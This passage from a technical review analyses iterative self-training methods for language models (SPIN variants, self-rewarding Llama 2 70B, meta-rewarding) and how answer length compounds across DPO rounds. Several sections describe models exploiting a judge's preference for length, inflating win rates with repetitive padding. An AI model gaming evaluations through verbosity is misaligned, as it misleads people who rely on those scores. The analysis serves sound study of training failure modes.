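With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the multiplier is −9.5 instead of −9, which is slightly worse. With $\lambda$ at 2, the update is stable, but the model closes half of the original gap in the first round and then stays there. Any benefit in practice must come from the pull's effect over a limited number of real updates.

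### Changing the loss

Wang, Chen and colleagues, who saw SPIN peak at iteration 2, proposed a loss that treats each answer separately. With equal numbers of human and generated answers it is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y)) + \log\sigma(-r(y'))\big], \qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}.$$

The model learns to classify each answer as human or generated, with a separate loss term for each kind. SPIN can make the human answer less probable, but here any such drop raises the loss term for human answers. The paper reports that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 37.68% to 46.02%, and that the method did better with 50,000 human answers than ordinary fine-tuning did with 200,000. The paper attributes the stability to the separate terms, but the method also gives the log ratio a coefficient of 1, where the original SPIN used 0.1. With a coefficient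 of 1, an ideal round matches the data distribution exactly, so it doesn't overshoot.

Largely the same researchers then wrote *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which introduces T-SPIN. It identifies two problems with SPIN. One is unstable training, which the paper attributes to the advantage of human answers over generated ones vanishing as the model improves. The other is that SPIN rewards a change in probability, while a model generates text according to probability itself. Suppose the human answer goes from 0.02 to 0.03 and the generated one from 0.08 to 0.06. SPIN counts this as progress, yet the model is still twice as likely to write the generated answer. In their own SPIN run at iteration 1, nearly half of the samples had this kind of mismatch. (Part of that could be due to length, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability.)

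T-SPIN's loss has two comparisons:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')) + w\,\ell(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0))\big].$$

Training teaches the model to score the human answer $y$ above the latest generated answer $y'$, and $y'$ above $y_0$, an answer from the initial model. The $y_0$ answers never change, so the second comparison still provides a training signal when $y$ and $y'$ look alike. In the experiments, this comparison has weight $w=0$ in the first round and $w=0.1$ afterwards. (The paper writes β for $w$, but it is unrelated to the DPO coefficient.) An entropy constraint with weight $\alpha$, set to 1 in the experiments, replaces SPIN's penalty for moving away from the previous model with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy $\pi$ is then proportional to $e^{c/\alpha}$, where $c$ is the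 score that separates human from generated answers. Solving for the score gives $c=\alpha\log\pi$, which doesn't involve a reference model.

In theory, SPIN leaves a model unchanged once it matches the data, but T-SPIN, which drops the reference, would not. At that point, T-SPIN's first comparison is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability, so it would push the model away from the data. No run has come close enough to matching the data for this to matter.

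The experiments ran for five rounds and used 50,000 UltraChat examples, starting once from the Zephyr model used in the original SPIN experiment and once from its base model, Mistral-7B. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, T-SPIN | Zephyr, T-SPIN without $y_0$ | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 42.51 | 42.51 |
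| Iteration 0 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 | 42.60 | 42.71 |
| Iteration 1 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 | 42.52 | 43.32 |
| Iteration 2 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 | 42.30 | 43.56 |
| Iteration 3 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 | 41.30 | 44.90 |
| Iteration 4 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

The ten-test average understates SPIN's decline on Zephyr. SPIN's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum word count, rose from 2.76 to 22.88 over the five rounds, despite a small dip at iteration 1. The average of the other nine tests rose from 42.5 to 44.1 at iteration 2, but by the end of the five rounds it had fallen back to 42.6, with clear losses on tests of knowledge. On Mistral-7B, SPIN never produced a meaningful gain.

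T-SPIN's average score did not decline in any round, but its gains on Zephyr shrank after iteration 1, so it seems to have reached a higher plateau rather than avoided one. The version without $y_0$ did worst in the second round, when its GSM8K score fell from 36.20 to 29.89 while full T-SPIN's rose to 40.64. The initial answers therefore helped most while human and generated answers were still easy to tell apart. A vanishing advantage does not easily explain this result, which fits better with the older answers stabilizing training, as they did for Alami and colleagues. Putting the reference model back into T-SPIN lowered the average in every round, so the mismatch between reward and generation may also matter.

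### The claim about 25% of the data

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* also claims that T-SPIN matches or beats supervised fine-tuning with a quarter of the human answers. On Zephyr, T-SPIN with 50,000 examples reached 42.56 after two rounds, compared with 42.01 for fine-tuning on all 200,000 and 40.65 for fine-tuning on the same 50,000. But Hugging Face had already trained this Zephyr model on all 200,000, so the comparison shows that T-SPIN makes better use of examples the model has already seen, not that it needs fewer of them.

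Zephyr also started with an oddly low IFEval score of 2.76, compared with 23.63 for its base model. Fine-tuning for chat should not cause such a drop, and the most likely explanation is a mismatch between the format the model had learnt and the test's format. IFEval and GSM8K together account for almost nine tenths of T-SPIN's total gain, and part of that may be recovery from the bad start. Fine-tuning on UltraChat200k raised the average here by 3.45 points, whereas Chen and colleagues saw their average fall when they trained the same model for another epoch on the same data.

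Mistral-7B is a fairer test because it had not been through this fine-tuning. The claim holds in that run, but T-SPIN passed the supervised model's score of 44.17 only in the fourth round, by a small margin that depends largely on a ten-point jump on IFEval.

### A plateau on spreadsheet formulas

The clearest plateau comes from *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the much narrower task of turning a question about a table into a spreadsheet formula. A program can run each formula and compare its result with the reference formula's.

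Plain SPIN treats every formula that differs from the reference as wrong. `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` gives the same result as `SUM(A1:A5)`, but SPIN would penalise whichever one the dataset did not use, so it may favour a formula in one example and penalise it in another. Xie estimates that 15–20% of generated formulas are correct alternatives of this kind. Xie's variant, FormulaSPIN, discards exact matches and formulas that fail to run. It gives formulas with wrong results full weight and correct alternatives a weight of at most 0.25.

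| Model | SPIN, exact match | FormulaSPIN, exact match | FormulaSPIN, correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 68.2 | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| Iteration 0 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 82.5 |
| Iteration 1 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 84.7 |
| Iteration 2 | 71.1 | 74.1 | 86.9 |
| Iteration 3 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 87.1 |

On Sheetpedia, a set of 2,167 examples from real spreadsheets that differ from the training data, exact match rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four iterations. It then fell to 68.9% and rose to 69.2%, changes of a few formulas each.

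Xie attributes the levelling off to the model making fewer mistakes, which leaves less to learn from, and sees it as the convergence that SPIN's theory predicts. The data support this only weakly, because there were still plenty of mistakes to learn from. Among the formulas generated for training, the share with wrong results fell from about 11.5% at iteration 0 to 9.9% at iteration 3. (These figures were calculated by subtracting the shares with correct results and syntax errors from 100%.)

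The training settings are a more obvious explanation for the plateau. Xie followed Chen and colleagues in cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value and raising β from 0.1 to 5.0, both in iteration 3, the fourth round. The share of correct results rose by 1.4, 2.2 and 2.2 points in the first three rounds, so progress was not fading as the mistakes ran out. It rose by only 0.2 points in the fourth, when the new settings let the model change very little.

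Some of the paper's details don't fit together well. FormulaSPIN scores 68.5% at iteration 0 in one table and 70.1% in another. Xie credits much of the improvement to the adaptive weight for correct alternatives, but given the reported shares, that weight would have risen only from about 0.130 to 0.138. A fixed weight of 0.10 nevertheless scored 2.6 points lower on exact match. The broad pattern may well hold, but it would be unwise to rely on small differences.

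Plain SPIN peaked at iteration 1 on the same task and then fell, so a narrow task with checkable answers is not enough to prevent a decline. The check keeps correct answers from counting as mistakes. Open questions have far more acceptable answers than spreadsheet formulas do, and no program can pick them out, so SPIN probably penalises many good answers in ordinary chat data. The narrow task also suits SPIN because exact match gives credit for copying the reference formula, which is what SPIN trains the model to do. Even plain SPIN ended above its starting point on this task. On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, SPIN trained the model to imitate dataset answers, while GPT-4o judged it on something else.

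### Why the runs are hard to compare

Almost everything that could affect the outcome varies between the runs.

| SPIN run | Starting model | Pairs per round | Rejected answers from | β | Measure | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 50,000, then 100,000 | Latest two models | 0.1, then 5.0 | Six benchmarks | Rises and flattens |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, after brief fine-tuning | 4,000–5,000 | Latest model | 0.1 | GPT-4o as judge | Swings around the start |
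| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Zephyr-7B | 50,000 | Latest model | Not listed | Ten benchmarks | Peaks in third round |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Mistral-7B | 50,000 | Latest model | Not listed | Ten benchmarks | Flat, with a dip |
| Xie | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after task fine-tuning | 50,000, then 100,000 | Latest two models | 0.1, then 5.0 | Exact match | Peaks in second round |

The two Zephyr runs are the most closely matched, with the same starting model, dataset, optimiser and batch size. Their GSM8K scores began about a point apart and were still close at iteration 2, at 38.06 for Chen and colleagues and 36.62 in the repeat. At iteration 3, the original rose to 38.97 and the repeat fell to 33.32. By then, Chen and colleagues had cut the learning rate, raised β and kept the previous round's answers in the training data. The repeat used only new answers, and its list of training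 settings omits the learning rate. If the repeat kept its learning rate at the original value, the changes that make the original curve poor evidence of convergence may also have prevented a decline in that run.

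## Self-Rewarding on Llama 2 70B over three rounds

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried self-rewarding training on Llama 2 70B. Unlike SPIN, this method has no fixed outside answers. The model's win rate rose by about five points in each of the first two self-generated rounds, without a plateau. Another round, added later, raised it by half as much. Over the first two rounds, the model's answers also more than doubled in length, and its scores on most benchmarks fell.

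### From seed data to preference pairs

Yuan and colleagues took their seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them. They selected 3,200 opening prompts in English, each with a top-ranked answer. They used supervised fine-tuning on these alone to produce a comparison model, the SFT baseline.

The model also had to learn to grade. Open Assistant has rankings but no written verdicts, so the researchers had the SFT baseline give each ranked answer a short justification and a score out of five. They kept the verdicts only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Many answers scored 4, so the researchers discarded some of those verdicts to even out the scores. This left 1,630 verdicts for training and 541 for testing. Fine-tuning the base model on the 3,200 answers and the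 1,630 training verdicts produced M1.

The grading prompt scores an answer by adding up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being comprehensive, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert and tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous. The SFT baseline agreed with the human order on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, compared with 26.6% with an earlier prompt that instead described five grades to choose from.

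None of the five points explicitly depends on whether the answer is true. The Southampton answer with invented percentages would easily earn the first three points and might look expert enough for the fifth, while the cautious answer, in which the model admits it has no current data, could lose the second. A judge may still mark down a claim it recognises as false, but here the judge is the same model that wrote the claim, so it may not recognise the error.

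For each self-generated round, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts from eight examples, and filters removed prompts too similar to existing ones. The model in training sampled four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores and trained the model with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

The researchers trained M2 on 3,964 pairs from M1's answers, and M3 on 6,942 pairs from M2's answers. According to the published version of the paper, the second set is larger because Yuan and colleagues used 15,000 prompts instead of 5,000. The share of prompts that gave a usable pair therefore fell from 79% to 46%. The obvious explanation is ties, which yield no pair, though unreadable scores could account for some of the loss. Either M2's four answers had become harder to tell apart or its scores had bunched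 together. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up partly by the same researchers, reports both problems with this five-point scale: frequent ties between answers of similar quality, and scores that rose gradually towards the maximum during training.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model did not always follow the scoring format, and its scores mostly converged on 4. The two rounds then yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models improved far less. The rejected answers also mattered, since adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought no improvement over the SFT baseline (29% wins against 30%). SPIN's gains likewise came from contrasting two answers.

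Two models outside the loop also influenced training. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on more than a million human annotations, wrote the prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when each round should stop. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 updates and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. Claude 2 therefore influenced which model went into the next round, though it never scored a training pair.

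### The gains

| Model | New training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Gain | MT-Bench | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Seed data | 9.94% | – | 6.78 | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs | 15.38% | 5.44 | 7.01 | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs | 20.44% | 5.06 | 7.25 | 2,552 |
| M4 | Pairs from M3 | 22.97% | 2.53 | – | – |

Lengths are in characters. Neither the gains of 5.44 and 5.06 points nor the MT-Bench gains of 0.23 and 0.24 show a plateau. Yuan and colleagues stopped at M3 in the first version of the paper, released in January 2024, and wrote only that the improvement probably saturates in realistic settings.

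The version of the paper that appeared in July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds M4. In it, Yuan and colleagues point to the shrinking gains and expect improvement to stop eventually. One smaller gain on one test is weak evidence for this. The last two gains differ by 2.5 points, and with 805 prompts, the standard error on that difference could be as large as 3.4 points.

A better reason to think progress was slowing is that a five-point gain is proportionally smaller from 15% than from 10%. The odds of winning (the win rate divided by the rate of not winning) rose by 65% from M1 to M2, 41% from M2 to M3 and 16% from M3 to M4. The 41% rise came even though that round used 75% more pairs than the one before. Unlike Chen and colleagues with SPIN, the researchers did not weaken the training in later rounds. They list a single learning-rate schedule and a single β. The run was probably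 slowing down, though it was still improving on this measure.

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models directly on 256 other prompts.

| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 against SFT baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| M2 against SFT baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| M3 against SFT baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
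| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

Learning to grade neither helped nor hurt M1's answers. M2 then clearly beat M1, and M3 clearly beat M2 by a slightly smaller margin.

The improvement was uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, the role-play score rose from 7.65 for M1 to 8.73 for M3, while coding rose only from 4.10 to 4.20. Reasoning rose from 4.35 to 4.80 but stayed below the SFT baseline's 5.30. Gains on AlpacaEval were also uneven, with little improvement in mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

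The researchers checked GPT-4's verdicts against their own on 50 prompts. For each prompt, three of them compared an answer from M1, M2 or M3 with one from the SFT baseline, without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority decided. The advantage over the baseline grew with each successive model, as it did in GPT-4's verdicts. This makes it less likely that the gains were a quirk of GPT-4's judging, but 50 prompts is a small sample and the researchers had a stake in the result. They could also see how long each answer was, which may have influenced their choices.

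### What the win rate cannot settle

Mean answer length rose by 42% in the first self-generated round and by 64% in the second. GPT-4 judged that 96% of the AlpacaEval instructions needed an answer of a paragraph or less, but M3's answers averaged about 400 words. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the results.

Length could have contributed a great deal to the gain in win rate from M1 to M3. Dubois and colleagues produced a 41-point swing, about four times that gain, just by asking for concise or detailed answers. This does not show that length produced the gain, because longer answers can also be better, and M2 and M3 may have included useful details that M1 left out. The win rate can rise with either length or quality, so it cannot separate their effects, and Yuan and colleagues report no length-controlled rate.

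The two rates can even move in opposite directions. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried several versions of a fourth self-rewarding round on Llama 3 8B Instruct, all starting from the same third-round model but differing in how strongly pair selection favoured short answers.

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After third round | 34.59% | 34.87% | 1,967 |
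| Fourth round, no preference for short answers | 36.11% | 34.68% | 2,063 |
| Fourth round, strong preference for short answers | 31.95% | 35.83% | 1,806 |

By plain win rate, the first version of the fourth round was an improvement and the second was a clear setback. The length-controlled win rate ranks the two versions in the opposite order. These changes in win rate are small enough for noise to matter, but the changes in length were also small, at 96 and 161 characters, compared with the 1,000-character increase from M2 to M3.

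This affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. If length accounted for much of the gain from M2 to M3, answer quality may have levelled off a round earlier than the win rate did. If M4's answers were not much longer than M3's, the last gain may have been smaller only because length added less to it. Yuan and colleagues give average lengths only up to M3. Length-controlled scores for all four models would help decide between these possibilities, and the researchers could compute them from the answers they already have.

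MT-Bench does not resolve the question, because GPT-4 grades it too. Tests with known answers do not depend on GPT-4's grades, and they showed the opposite trend.

### Falling scores on known answers

| Benchmark | Llama 2 | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 | Change, M1 to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −5.79 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 |
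| SIQA (social situations) | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 | −3.74 |
| Natural Questions (factual search queries) | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −3.62 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −2.57 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.80 | 82.59 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 | −2.13 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 85.30 | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −1.70 |
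| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | +0.03 |
| OBQA (elementary science facts) | 60.20 | 57.80 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 |
| **Average** | **63.1** | **62.7** | **64.4** | **62.9** | **61.8** | **−2.6** |

Seven of the nine scores fell in both self-generated rounds. Chance could explain some of the falls individually, such as GSM8K's, which comes to 34 questions out of 1,319. But it can't easily explain so many scores falling twice.

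Yuan and colleagues read the same figures differently and write that their models did not lose ability. They compare M3 with Llama 2 and the SFT baseline, and that comparison gives their claim some support: M3's average is only about one point lower than either, and its GSM8K score is higher than both. But M1 was already well above the SFT baseline, mostly because it scored almost ten points higher on GSM8K. M1 and the baseline differed only in the grading examples, which may have helped because they contain short written reasoning that ends in a number. M1 is therefore the right starting point for measuring the effect of training the model on its own answers. The average fell by 1.5 points from M1 to M2 and by another 1.1 from M2 to M3, which is drift, even though the win rate was rising.

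How much ability the model really lost is less certain. On ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SIQA, PIQA and OBQA, the model does not write an answer, and the researchers caution that these tests are far from what they trained it to do. That caution does not apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model writes an answer and a program checks it against the key. Even there, style could affect the scores, since a model that tends to write long answers may put the right date in a sentence that an exact-match check rejects.

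Yuan and colleagues also suggest that prompts modelled on Open Assistant do little to exercise these skills, so scores might stay level or drop. They point to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, whose developers saw similar losses and called them an alignment tax. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, prompts from a wider range of sources might reverse the decline. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later cites Yuan and colleagues for the claim that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

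### Whether the judge improved

The case for self-rewarding over a fixed reward model depends on the model getting better at judging answers as it gets better at writing them. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the 541 human-written answers they had set aside, checking how often the model's scores ranked two answers to the same prompt as humans did.

| Measure | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
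| Pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The large rise came from the grading examples. The self-generated rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points, although their data contained almost nothing resembling grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. The gains are small for a test of this size. With 2.85 answers per prompt on average, the 541 answers make up roughly 500 pairs, so the model judged about nine more pairs correctly after the first of these rounds and another seven after the second.

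The second row is more relevant to training, because the chosen answer in each pair is the one the judge scored highest. Of the answers M3 gave a perfect score, 43.2% were the ones people liked best, compared with about 35% for answers picked at random. M3 also did slightly worse than M2 on this measure, which weakens the case that the judge was still improving.

Even a clear rise on this test would not show that the model had become a better judge of its own new answers. Human answers to one prompt often differ in obvious ways, while the model's own answers can be nearly identical. In one of the grading examples, someone answers "Who are you?" by admitting to being a human pretending to be the assistant, and gets 1 out of 5. The published paper also prints a pair of answers that M1 wrote and scored, about taking better photos with a phone. Both give the same eight tips in almost the same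 words, with two of them in a different order, and the most visible difference is the chosen answer's closing paragraph on the value of practice. A judge could rank the human answers perfectly and still have no good reason to prefer one of these to the other.

The test also counts every pair of human answers, whereas training uses only the answers with the highest and lowest of four scores, and a score is often extreme because the judge has made a mistake. Training can then pass these mistakes on to the next model. The human answers in the test stay the same, so the test can't detect a fault that appears only in the model's newer answers. *CREAM*, a later paper on self-rewarding, notes more generally that nothing in the method guarantees accurate scores or rankings. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but for a different reward, the log-probability that the model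 gives to its own answer.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with some length control, and tested the judge on two kinds of answer. One test compared the judge's assessments with human rankings of Open Assistant answers. In the other, the judge scored the original Llama model's seven answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

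| Model | Agreement with people on human answers | Agreement with GPT-4 on model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| After first round | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| After second round | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| After third round | 60.2% | 61.1% |
| After fourth round | 61.5% | 64.4% |

The steady rise that Yuan and colleagues saw on human answers did not recur. After the second round, agreement with people fell while agreement with GPT-4 rose, so neither test's results would have predicted the other's. The paper attributes the fall to the model's answers probably shifting away from the human ones. A third test used 170 pairs of model answers on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. The judge's agreement on these pairs stayed between 51% and 57% throughout, not much better than chance. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for human judges and, like them, tends to favor longer answers.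 Both sets of model answers also came from the original Llama model, so these tests don't directly measure how well the judge ranks the latest model's answers, which is what each new round depends on.

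## How answers grow longer from round to round

Average answer length in the Llama 2 70B run rose from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over two self-generated rounds, although nobody had asked for longer answers. A small preference for length in the scoring is enough to cause this, because each round of training starts from the result of the last and amplifies the preference further. The same thing can happen when the model doesn't score its own answers. In the clearest case, answers grew to about 5,600 characters under a fixed external reward model, and about two fifths of the later gain in win rate disappears after adjusting for length. But win rates also rose in runs where length stayed flat, so length can't explain all of the gains.

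### How a small preference compounds

In an example with invented numbers, a model's answers average 1,000 characters. For each prompt, the model writes two equally good answers, one of 1,200 characters and one of 800. The judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. The chosen answers average 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 800 = 1,040 characters, and the rejected ones average 960.

If developers trained the model to reproduce the chosen answers, its average would rise to about 1,040. DPO can push it much further, because its loss depends on the contrast between the two answers. Suppose the judge's preference amounts to a reward of $c$ per character. The ideal DPO solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the length part of the reward multiplies it by $e^{c|y|/\beta}$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. If lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the average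 moves to

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

If the longer of two answers is preferred 60% of the time when they differ by 400 characters, then $c = \log(0.6/0.4)/400 \approx 0.001$. With $s$ at 200 and β at 0.1, an ideal round adds about 405 characters, ten times the 40-character gap between the chosen answers and the average. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the table uses an assumed rise of 24% per round.

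| Round | Average before | Chosen | Rejected | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 960 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 1,240 | 1,290 | 1,190 | 1,538 |
| 3 | 1,538 | 1,599 | 1,476 | 1,907 |

By round 2, even the rejected answers are longer than the chosen answers of round 1. Answers keep growing at the same rate as long as the judge's choices depend on relative differences in length and the relative spread of lengths stays the same. The reference model does little to limit this growth because developers replace it every round. SPIN takes its chosen answers from a fixed dataset, so its selection step doesn't feed the growth, and on Llama 3.1 8B its answer lengths went up and down instead.

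There is good evidence for each step. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how a reward model magnifies a slight bias in its data. In one question-answering dataset, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, only 2% of the increase came from anything other than length. (On two other datasets it was 27% and 53%.)

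DPO magnifies the bias too. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on human preferences between dialogue answers. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the others 75.7, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. They also measured the reward implied by DPO, which is β times the log ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to an answer. This reward barely depended on length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation for the model's own new answers, which become the next round's data in repeated training.

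The way DPO calculates its loss may be part of the cause. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long answer can move the margin more than a short one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO training is inherently sensitive to length, and reports answers 10–40% shorter after correcting for this.

### A fixed reward model and answers of 5,600 characters

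Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three iterations of DPO on OpenChat 3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. The first iteration trained on the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a public dataset whose answers GPT-4 had ranked. In iterations 2 and 3, the latest model wrote its own two answers to each prompt, and Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model trained on Nectar, picked the better one. The researchers ran these later iterations both with and without a length penalty.

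| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Iteration 1, no penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Iteration 3, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| Iteration 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Iteration 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

These are AlpacaEval 2.0 results, and that test counts length in characters. The GPT-4 baseline averages 2,049. (The paper's text gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled rate as 12%, but 12 points is the gap between its two win rates.)

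Without the penalty, answers grew by a factor of 2.7 over the two self-generated iterations, or about 65% per iteration. The same separate reward model scored the answers throughout, so answers can grow longer even when a model does not judge itself. This growth requires a scorer with some preference for length and new answers from the latest model.

Much of the added text was repetition. Asked why the moon is visible during the day, the unpenalised model listed six reasons, summarised them, repeated most of them in a second list and finished with a third list. It also claimed that a full moon looks brighter than the sun. Its answer on how to teach a cat French reached the output length limit, so the average length would have been higher without that limit. GPT-4 still preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 57.6% of comparisons.

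The two unpenalised iterations that followed the first round of DPO raised AlpacaEval's plain win rate by 27 points but lowered the scores on two other tests that use GPT-4 as judge. The Arena-Hard score, which the first round had raised from 13.0% to 22.1%, fell to 18.1%. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.50 to 6.41, below the 6.59 at the start.

### What a length penalty changes

The penalty comes from the derivation by Park and colleagues, which follows DPO's own with one extra term. They subtract $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original reinforcement-learning problem:

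$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best model is then $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x).$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

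The extra term discourages length despite its plus sign, because training can't change the lengths of answers already in the data. If the chosen answer is longer, the term makes the loss small from the start, so the pair has little effect on the model. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues used, a pair starts with a weight of 0.12 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.50 without the term. In the bell-curve example, with $c$ also measured per token, the shift in average length becomes $(c-\alpha)s^2/\beta$, so growth stops when the penalty $\alpha$ equals $c$, the judge's preference for length.

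With the penalty, average length stayed near 2,000 characters. The length-controlled win rate ended five points higher than without the penalty, and the plain win rate seven points lower. The penalised model scored 7.02 on MT-Bench. Its Arena-Hard score was 20.7%, above the unpenalised model's but below the 22.1% from a single round. The reward model also scored the answers generated for iteration 3 higher than those for iteration 2 (−4.31 against −5.28), even though the model writing them had become slightly more concise on AlpacaEval, so something other than length was improving.

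Park and colleagues suggest that a length penalty can raise quality as well as shorten answers because length is an easy feature to learn, and ordinary DPO exploits it before learning harder ones. In their dialogue experiment, answers trained without a penalty almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked there and did not improve again. With a penalty, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Length exploitation may therefore cause some plateaus, at least within a round.

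The penalty did not prevent every kind of drift. The model's GSM8K score fell from 73.7% after iteration 1 to 66.4% after iteration 2 and 65.8% after iteration 3. The fall began in the iteration that introduced the penalty, which may have shortened the written working needed for mathematics. A GSM8K score for the unpenalised run would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

The length-controlled win rate also kept rising in the penalised run, by 11.7, 12.7 and 8.4 points in successive rounds. The odds of winning rose by 94%, 75% and 40%, so the gains slowed but did not plateau. These figures may overstate the improvement, since GPT-4 ranked the data used to train the reward model and also judged the final answers.

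### A model that also judges its judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* aims to improve the model's judging as well as control the length of its answers. It starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on grading examples. In each round the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer eleven times. The average scores determine the answer pairs, as in ordinary self-rewarding. For each prompt, the researchers also take the answer whose eleven scores vary most. The model then acts as a meta-judge and compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The researchers use the results to rank the judgments by Elo score, and the best and worst form a preference pair. DPO trains on both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and only on answer pairs after that.

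The researchers control length when they select answer pairs. A parameter $\rho$ sets how close to the top score an answer must be to count as equally good. The shortest answer in that top group is chosen, and the longest answer in a matching bottom group is rejected. The Southampton answers from earlier had scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7. With $\rho$ at 0.4, each group spans 0.4 of the 1.6-point range, or 0.64 points. The 4.0 answer is therefore chosen if it is shorter than the 4.3 answer, and the 3.3 answer is rejected if it is longer than the 2.7 answer. With $\rho$ at 0, selection depends only on the scores.

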